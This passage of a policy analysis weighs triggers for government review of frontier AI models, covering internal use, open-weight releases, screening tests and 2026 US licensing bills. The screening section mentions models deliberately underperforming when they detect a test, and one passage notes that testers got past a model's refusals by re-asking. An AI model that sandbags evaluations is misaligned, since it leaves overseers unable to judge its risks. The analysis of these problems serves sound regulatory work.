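The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until January 2029. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within five months in 2026, and at that pace about seven more versions would appear during the delay. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but until they are in place, the Secretary would have to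 rely largely on companies to report problems.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Maloy's support helps, but the sponsors would need many more Republicans if President Trump opposed the bill.

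### Disclosing how much of the research AI does

A less demanding option is to make companies disclose how much of their development work they give to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed this in October 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the group's framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

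A House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a similar aim. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators could request a company's own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. They would also test whether a model can do AI research by itself. But the bill builds on voluntary testing agreements between the government and developers, so a company without an agreement might not have to disclose anything.

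Disclosure would take little effort, and officials could use it to spot a company handing over its research to AI faster than expected. But the figures would be hard to compare. An engineer who approves 500 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each. One company might count that as human review while another does not, so two companies with the same practices could report very different totals. Officials would need to define human review before requesting the figures.

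A law could also use the share of unreviewed work as a trigger. For example, a company that left more than half of its AI-written code unreviewed might have to submit its next model for testing before internal use. But this would reward companies for understating the share.

### A waiting period before AI builds its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different restriction on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or deploying it internally. They might then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom.

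The wait would restrict only one kind of internal use, so employees could still study the model and build safeguards. A 30-day government review would fit into 60 days, but not into Anthropic's 14.

Even so, the burden on a fast-moving company would be heavy. The three Mythos releases were about ten weeks apart on average. If Anthropic finished new models at the same rate and had to wait 90 days, it could never use its newest model for this research, because another would be ready before the wait ended. Amodei wants to slow this process, so he may see that as an advantage. A company that waits voluntarily falls behind rivals that don't, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone.

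Common Dreams reports that some safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### The case against review before internal use

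Requiring review before internal use would regulate research, because researchers have to run a model to learn why it gives deceptive answers or whether a new safeguard works. A 30-day wait before any use would delay this safety work along with all other work on the model.

Stix and colleagues draw lessons from other dangerous industries. American law already requires a licence to operate a research reactor and registration to hold certain pathogens, even if the laboratory never sells anything. These rules show that the law can reasonably regulate what happens inside a laboratory. But regulators can list dangerous pathogens in advance, whereas they have to test most AI models to find out which are dangerous.

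It is also hard to say when internal use begins. Suppose a developer saves a version of a model every week during a 13-week training run. Five engineers try the sixth version for coding, and 1,000 employees use the tenth. The engineers' trial might count as either testing or use, and SB 53's word "extensively" leaves much of that judgment to the developer. A law could instead name events that leave a record, such as the first time a model can change the company's code without a person's approval, or the first time it works on its successor. Officials could check the company's logs if the law required the company to keep them.

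The number of unfinished models is another problem. On the earlier forecast, about 34 new models are expected to cross 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, and three teams could give each one a 30-day review. If officials also had to review ten internal versions of each, they would need about 28 more teams. The forecast leaves out models that companies never release. Further training could also make a review's results out of date within weeks.

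Evaluators inside the companies could work faster because they would not have to start again with each version. If ten companies were at the frontier, placing two teams in each would require 20 teams. But evaluators who spend years at one company may become too sympathetic to it, so the government would probably have to rotate them.

Good evaluators and good tests are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, found that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations. It therefore argues for licensing private testers and building up the field. The shortage would also affect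 review at release, but a law that required earlier review would need reliable tests sooner.

These objections are strong against a full review of every internal version. They are much weaker against a security check before a large training run and a short test before the finished model is allowed to act without approval or help build its successor. Researchers could begin studying the model immediately under restricted conditions, and the 30-day examination could wait until release.

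### Which triggers work this early

The table shows when officials could apply each trigger.

| Point in the model's life | Harm possible by then | Usable triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | None from this model | Developer; planned compute; capability as a forecast |
| During training | Theft of unfinished weights; action against outside systems | Developer; planned compute; capability in early tests |
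| Internal use | Damage to the company's systems; misuse by staff; flaws passed to successors | Developer; compute; capability |
| Release | Misuse and accidents among customers | Developer; compute; capability; reach as a forecast or cap |

A developer trigger applies from the start and can cover a model that the company never intends to release. It therefore suits evaluators who work inside a company and follow its projects continuously.

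Planned compute can also serve as an early trigger, but the law should count all the training a developer plans. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example crosses 10²⁶ FLOP only during reinforcement learning. If the law counted only compute already used, employees could use an unfinished version for weeks before the total reached the threshold. A developer that planned the reinforcement learning from the start should notify officials before pre-training.

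A capability trigger is more useful after the main training run, when tests for hacking or AI research skills could determine which models need closer review before they get wider permissions.

A reach trigger cannot work for internal use, because a model that nobody outside the company uses has a reach of zero. A law could count running copies instead of users, since 1,000 copies can do more damage than one. But a company can start another 1,000 copies in minutes, so officials would have to rely on a cap that the company agreed to before it started using the model.

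## Open-weight release: exempt it or review it first

A developer can't recall published weights the way it can switch off a model it uses internally, so a mistaken open-weight release is harder to correct than any other kind. Even so, the American government decided in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary review.

### What the developer gives up

After the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and added a new filter. It could not have done this if people had already downloaded the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. Monitoring, request filters and account bans all depend on control of access, so the developer loses them permanently when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights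 can often reverse that training easily.

The developer also can't screen or count its users. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the report, such figures could drastically understate the total, because a company that runs a model on its own servers leaves no billing record with OpenRouter.

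### What openness gives

Much of the appeal of open weights comes from the developer's same lack of control. A hospital can run a model on its own servers without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer can't alter or withdraw it. Companies can also adapt the model. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease without a signal, using a model small enough to run on a phone.

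Open weights also reduce prices, because any company with servers can offer the same model. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can get the same savings as everyone else.

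In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, argue that openness lets outside researchers examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Some research does need the weights, including part of AISI's own work. But Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included a full account of the training data, so outsiders can study what such a model does more easily than why it does it.

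The comparison with software also has a limit. Users install a patch because the flaw could hurt them. If a developer publishes a safer version of an open-weight model, a criminal who benefits from the old version has no reason to replace it.

### The American exemption

White House officials told leading AI companies about the exemption at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Accounts differ slightly on its scope. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for American companies' open models, while The Straits Times says it covers Chinese ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said it covers open models generally. These accounts are compatible if the framework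 covers only closed models, as Axios' sources said.

The administration has not published its reasons. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a conference that it wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. An AFP report in The Standard suggests the aim was probably to stay competitive with China. Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Another, more practical reason is that a voluntary American scheme could not make Moonshot submit anything.

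Dario Amodei had argued for the opposite rule a week earlier, in a post published by Anthropic. He wanted mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He denied wanting to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought testing should settle whether open models add risk.

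Others objected to how the exemption divides the burden. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

Critics of Amodei's position suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open ones. Both companies' arguments need checking on their merits, and a rule that tests equally capable models in the same way is hard to dismiss as protectionism. It could still be harder on publishers that give their models away, because they may have less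 revenue to pay for the testing.

As far as is publicly known, the exemption still stands in December 2026, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the framework is unpublished. The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua, China's state news agency, drew on American media to report in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. Congress could also change the exemption, although the FRONTIER Act's duties on publishing weights do not include government review.

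### The European rule

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties are to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

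If the developer of the earlier 400-billion-parameter model published its weights, the model would not get the European relief, because it took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the EU therefore presumes systemic risk. The American framework would exempt the same model however good it was at hacking. The 30-billion-parameter student model distilled from it took much less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would keep the European relief unless the Commission designated it.

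The Commission's guidelines also define open source narrowly. A licence that prohibits commercial use, or that requires companies with many users to ask for permission, doesn't qualify. Some models that people call open therefore get no exemption, whatever their size.

The European rule tracks risk better, because publishing the weights doesn't make a capable model any safer. But several of the duties depend on the provider still controlling the model. After publication, the provider won't hear about most serious incidents on other people's computers, and it can't reduce the risk from copies already in use. The duties are therefore most useful before publication.

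### The marginal-risk test

Most arguments for exempting open models depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, judges how easily society can defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to existing studies, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

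The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found that the evidence didn't justify restrictions at the time but didn't rule out a future need for them, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, but we can infer little from it about models that can carry out network attacks by themselves.

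The result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to break into company networks each year. With existing open models, and closed models whose safeguards mostly hold, 60 succeed. With a new open-weight model, 120 would succeed, so its release adds 60 break-ins. An analyst who compared it with the best closed model, tested without safeguards, might find that the release added nothing, but the criminals can't get that version. A model can be months behind the frontier and still be the most useful one available to them.

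The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, had reached step 11. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the institutes had previously seen only from closed models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected systems.

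The test can also miss increases that build up over several releases. Suppose the government blocks any release that would increase successful attacks by 10% or more, and ten developers in turn publish models that each raise the number by another 8%. Every model passes, but together they more than double the number of attacks (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16). Officials could prevent this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

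### How many months behind

Estimates from 2026 put the lag between open and closed models at about four to seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2; 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
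| AISI | Long simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

The cyber lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than it did short tasks. It also warns against applying its findings to other capabilities, so they are not evidence about biology.

All these figures measure past lags. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which matched the result of OpenAI's o1-preview on one benchmark 4.3 months later. It isn't clear whether 4.3 months was the lag when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. Today's lag depends on when an open model will match the current frontier, which nobody knows.

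The same article points out that the first model to pass a benchmark threshold has probably been a little lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck, which can make the lag look longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that the main comparisons use simple test setups, whereas people use models with elaborate coding tools. This difference could make the lag longer or shorter.

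### What defenders do with the time

The lag reduces risk only if defenders use the time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a lag of four to seven months would put the release of an open-weight model with the same hacking skills between August and November. AISI cautions that the earlier lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match that jump in ability, and Kimi K3 had not matched the leading models by late July. Still, the estimate gives defenders a rough idea of how quickly they need to work.

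Suppose a model can find ten weaknesses in a typical company's network, any of which would let an attacker in, and each has the same independent chance of having been repaired. If that chance is 50%, the probability that at least one weakness remains is 99.9%. The probability is still 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if the chance of repair is 90%, and about 10% if it is 99%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few repairs. Real companies can also detect an intruder or limit the damage, so incomplete repairs are more useful than this calculation suggests.

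Releasing the same model could therefore add a lot of risk in June and very little in December. A reviewer who asked only how far the model trailed the frontier would miss this, and would do better to ask whether defenders had repaired the weaknesses that a model of that strength can find. If they hadn't, the reviewer could delay the release for 90 days instead of refusing it. But if a foreign developer published an equivalent model after 30 days, the remaining 60 days of delay would protect almost nobody.

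Delay helps much less against biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. A software company can issue a repair within months, but a vaccine manufacturer can do little in that time. Being four months behind the frontier is therefore a poor reason to exempt a model with serious biological capabilities.

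### Whether safeguards survive alteration

Open-weight models would be easier to exempt from review if their safeguards lasted. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but the results for safeguards added late in training have been discouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could defeat methods that had seemed durable in earlier tests.

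Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering is less useful against a user who has the right documents and only needs help understanding them. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit.

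By 2026 these methods had not made the leading open models safe. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Amodei points to newer work by Anthropic and AE Studio, a research company, on training models in separable modules. He says only that it is promising, and his own company helped do the research.

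For now, reviewers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and test the model accordingly. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better in biology than existing open models, which helped persuade the company to publish the weights. An outside reviewer could repeat that test, although the result would go out of date as people found better ways to train the model.

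### Triggers for open weights

A developer trigger works for a large American publisher such as Meta. According to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, Meta calls its Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, though three Chinese open models scored higher on one test of coding tasks. The trigger works less well for small publishers, which can fine-tune someone else's weights cheaply. A revenue test such as the FRONTIER Act's is particularly weak for open-weight releases, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it and foreign publishers' accounts are hard to check.

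A compute trigger applies equally to open and closed models, but which models it catches depends on the threshold. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot can use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. If we assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 145 days to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about two weeks to reach the European one of 10²⁵. A strong open model could therefore fall below the American threshold, especially if its developer used distillation.

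A trigger based on reach is hard to apply to open weights, because there are no users to count before publication and nobody can enforce a cap on users afterwards. A law could instead require developers to offer a model through their own servers for a period before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their assessment between those dates. Eleven days was enough for a preliminary test but not for a 30-day review, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

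A capability trigger is the best fit, but it may need a lower threshold for open weights. In the earlier example, the law required review of any model that scored at least 50 on a hacking test. If users could raise a published model's score by 15 points through further training, the threshold for open weights should be 35. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it didn't try special methods to improve their performance. However, a lower threshold would cover more harmless models and burden the developers that Mozilla and Nvidia most want to encourage.

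The trigger for review should depend on a model's capability, because officials can't establish its marginal risk until they have tested it. Marginal risk belongs in the standard that the model must then meet. A model with a score of 40 adds little risk if people can already download one with a score of 45, so it could pass quickly.

### Weights published abroad

A national law is hard to enforce against a foreign company that publishes open weights and doesn't need revenue from that country. If only American publishers had to wait for review, some of their customers would switch to unreviewed Chinese models. Sacks makes a broader version of this objection in Fortune (2026), where he predicts long queues and a disadvantage against China. The objection is strongest for models that Chinese developers have already matched, and weaker for an American model that would be the first open-weight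 model with a dangerous capability.

The bluntest response is to ban the use of unreviewed foreign models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* mentions July reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Amodei argues that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He is right about criminals, but a ban could still reduce accidents at companies that would otherwise use a faulty model.

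Sanctions put pressure on the publisher instead. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that improperly distil American models, Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A government could extend the threat to companies that publish dangerous weights without review. This might deter a company that needs foreign investors or chips, but sanctions can't recall weights that are already published.

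#### Duties on hosting sites

Most people get open weights from a few large websites, so a law could bar those sites from listing a model above the trigger until it passes review. China already gives app stores a similar duty for AI companions. A site could recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. But any change to the file changes the hash, so an altered copy under another name might get through. Determined users could also download the weights from a foreign site or share them directly.

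Duties on cloud companies would reach some users more effectively. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that large models need specialised hardware. Many customers therefore pay a company such as Amazon or Microsoft to run the model for them. That company knows its customers and can filter their requests, which restores part of the control the developer gave up. A law could require such filters for any model that had not passed review. It would not affect people with enough chips to run the model privately, or those running smaller models on a personal computer.

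Both duties would therefore work best against amateurs and careless businesses. That is still useful, because many people who might misuse a model lack the patience or skill to get round an obstacle. The duties would do little against a foreign intelligence service or a well-organised criminal group. The duties would also burden researchers, so sites and cloud companies would need an exception for people who study unreviewed models to find their weaknesses.

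#### Tests and incentives

When a government can't require review before publication, it can test the model afterwards. CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. Such a test can't stop the first download, but its results can show defenders which attacks to expect and give cloud companies a reason to add filters.

Governments can also make reviewed models more attractive. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. Companies that now choose Chinese models for their price would have a reviewed alternative, but criminals would still choose whichever model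 helped them most.

Reviewing foreign open-weight models before release would require an agreement with the publisher's government. Amodei thinks testing must be global to be effective and that China might cooperate on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten its own population too. Agreement on hacking would probably be harder, because states use the same skills for espionage and have less reason to let a rival examine their best models.

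## How the triggers work in combination

Lawmakers who use two triggers can join them with "and", which narrows the rule to releases that meet both, or with "or", which widens it to releases that meet either. They can also apply triggers in sequence, using a simple test to decide which models get a more demanding one.

American lawmakers have mostly combined triggers so that a rule applies only when all of them are met. In the state laws, for example, a company has the heavier duties only if it has trained a very large model and earned more than $500 million. A developer can avoid such a rule by staying below either threshold. The combination can also exclude releases for reasons unrelated to risk. One of the AI Kill Switch Act's two tests is based on what an operator earned from the system in the previous year, and a new system has no such earnings. This matters little for a power to shut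 down established products, but a review law with the same test would probably exempt most new products at launch.

An "or" rule is harder to escape because a developer has to stay below both thresholds. Overlapping laws can create an "or" rule unintentionally, since a company outside the federal rule may still fall under California's. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. If one passed, a developer would have to check its model against every law that applied. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones.

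### An example with 400 releases

Suppose developers release 400 models a year, of which ten are dangerous. Sixty releases meet a compute trigger, including seven dangerous ones, and 80 meet a developer trigger, including eight dangerous ones. Forty releases meet both triggers, and six of those are dangerous. So 100 releases meet at least one trigger (60 + 80 − 40), including nine of the ten dangerous ones (7 + 8 − 6).

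All these figures are invented. The table shows what each rule would require if a full review took one team 30 days and the teams worked continuously.

| Rule | Full reviews | Dangerous models reviewed | Harmless models reviewed | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and developer | 40 | 6 | 34 | 4 |
| Compute only | 60 | 7 | 53 | 5 |
| Developer only | 80 | 8 | 72 | 7 |
| Compute or developer | 100 | 9 | 91 | 9 |
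| Every release | 400 | 10 | 390 | 33 |

Changing "and" to "or" adds 60 reviews and catches three more dangerous models, or one for every 20 reviews. By the earlier rule of thumb, if a review costs $5 million and catching a dangerous model averts $1 billion of harm, reviews are worthwhile when more than one model in 200 is dangerous, so the wider rule is well worth its cost. Reviewing the other 300 releases would catch only one more dangerous model, which is below that threshold.

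The "or" rule is therefore the best of the five if the agency has nine teams, but with four teams it may do worse than the "and" rule. Four teams can complete about 48 reviews a year. Suppose they take models in random order, and the law lets a developer release a model once the review deadline passes, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would. The teams would then examine about half of the 100 models and catch four of the nine dangerous ones on average, compared with six under the "and" rule.

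### A short screen before the full review

The agency could instead give all 100 models a short capability test and fully review only those that do well on it. Suppose eight of the nine dangerous models and 16 of the 91 harmless ones do well. The agency carries out 24 full reviews and catches eight of the year's ten dangerous models. If each short test takes a team three days, the process takes 1,020 team-days (100 × 3 + 24 × 30), which three teams can complete within a year. This process catches two more dangerous models than the "and" rule and needs one fewer team.

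An agency with nine teams should still review all 100 models. The screen avoids 76 full reviews, which would cost $380 million, but it misses a dangerous model that would do $1 billion of harm. The case for a screen therefore depends more on the shortage of reviewers than on the price of a review.

It also depends on the quality of the screen. If the test sends only five of the nine dangerous models to the agency, the agency catches five, fewer than it would have caught with the "and" rule and no screen. This is quite possible if some models perform below their ability when they detect the test, or if their developers have trained them to fail it.

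The agency can greatly reduce the damage from a bad screen by sending the 40 models that meet both triggers straight to full review and screening only the other 60. If the screen works equally well on both groups, the agency carries out about 53 full reviews and catches 8.7 dangerous models on average. With the weaker screen, it still catches 7.7. This arrangement needs five teams instead of three.

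The agency could also fully review a random sample of the models that the screen cleared. The weaker screen clears 79 models, four of them dangerous. Eight random reviews a year would have a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four within a year, and a 73% chance within three years if nothing changed. That is slow, but without such checks officials might learn only after an accident that the screen was failing.

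Developers have a strong reason to cheat, because a model that does badly on a three-day test avoids a month of delay. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $400 million to deter a false declaration. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the bill's transparency and reporting rules. At that rate, a single violation would have to last more than 400 days for the fine to deter such a developer.

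### Five releases

The choice of triggers also affects which kinds of release get a review. Suppose a large laboratory spends $3 billion a year on AI development and has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can break into a company network without help. It could launch the model publicly to 100 million people, offer it to 50 partners or keep it for its own staff. A small firm plans to publish the weights of a hacking model that it distilled using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Another large company wants to change the tone of a chatbot with a billion users. The chatbot's model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train but can't carry out a network attack.

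The thresholds in the table are $1 billion of yearly AI spending, 10²⁶ operations, the ability to carry out the network attack, and 50 million users.

| Release | Developer | Compute | Capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's public launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model for 50 partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same model, internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
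| Small firm's open-weight hacking model | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Minor update to the chatbot | Yes, if updates count | Yes, if the original training counts | No | Yes |

The developer, compute and capability triggers produce the same result for the laboratory's model in all three rows, so a law that uses them still has to specify when review must take place. Requiring the reach trigger to be met as well would exempt both the partners' preview and internal use.

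The small firm's model shows the main weakness of applying the triggers in sequence. If officials run the capability test only on models that meet the developer or compute trigger, they will never test this one. Adding the capability trigger with "or" would bring the model under the rule, but officials would still need a reason to test it. A law could require any firm that advertises a model's ability to exploit software flaws to submit the model for the three-day test. A small firm could manage a test that short, and a seller of hacking tools can't easily hide what its products do. A firm that publishes such a model without advertising that ability would still avoid the test.

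The chatbot update needs the short check for everyday harm suggested earlier, but a rule based on the company or on total training compute could send it to the national security reviewers. A law could avoid this by using the triggers to decide which type of review a model needs, as well as whether it needs one. Dangerous capabilities would trigger the full security review and a very large audience would trigger the short check, so the laboratory's public launch would need both.

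### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would create a licensing system that requires developers of advanced AI models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues rank it with the SAFE AI Act draft as the strongest and most comprehensive federal legislation so far. Under both of these and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, proposed an earlier federal review body, the AI Safety Review Office, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024).

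#### The licence

Under a licence, a developer has to wait for officials to approve a model before releasing it, whereas under a power to block it can go ahead unless they intervene. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is partly right, because leading developers already show the government their models before launch, but for now they can legally refuse.

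A trigger that covers too many models does more harm under a licensing system. In the example with four teams and 100 models, 52 models a year were released unexamined under a law with a deadline. A licence without a deadline would keep those 52 off the market. If another 100 applications arrived the next year, 104 models would be waiting by the end of it, more than two years' work for the four teams. A licensing system therefore needs either a narrow trigger or many reviewers. It could also require a licence only for the few models that score highly on a screening test and permit the rest automatically.

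#### Which models it covers

Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. The first phrase suggests a relative trigger and the second an absolute one, so which models need review would depend heavily on how a legal definition combines them.

Suppose a licence were required only for models that are both dangerous and near the frontier. Of the five invented models in the section on capability, this rule would miss E, which was dangerous but well behind the leader. Requiring a licence for models that meet either condition would cover E and also A, which was the best of its time but harmless. It is better to require approval for any model above the danger threshold, including E. A needs only the short test, since it shows where the frontier is but can't yet do serious harm.

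The current voluntary framework is a poor source for the definition. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the framework's covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Read literally, "match or exceed" would exclude a model slightly worse than the leader. A company in a voluntary scheme can settle such doubts by talking to officials, but under a compulsory licence it could break the law by guessing wrong.

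#### Outside verifiers

Three months before he introduced the bill, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He called this one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted the law to require it of all companies. Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, also includes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

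These monitors would fit well with a licence. They could run the short test as soon as training finished, so the licensing office would begin with evidence from someone other than the developer. They could also tell officials about models the company was using internally, which a licence for release would not cover. But they couldn't be placed in every company that releases a model. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would continuously assess only the top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies.

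The government would also have to approve the verifiers and watch for conflicts of interest. If a developer can choose its own verifier and replace a strict one, verifiers have a reason to be lenient. The licensing office could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all covered developers. The office should still make the final decision, because it is hard to hold a private verifier responsible for keeping a product off the market.

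### How the rules compare

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that existing frameworks have converged on an approach to governance but differ in scope. The newer federal proposals differ in both approach and scope.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 outline starts with capability. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing covered models.

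Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework, which is not yet a bill, every AI company would need a federal charter. Congress would approve charters for companies worth at least $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, whichever company made them. This separate approval is necessary because a charter would last ten years, and a company could release dozens of models in that time.

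Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with a simpler test. The bill would require any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request.

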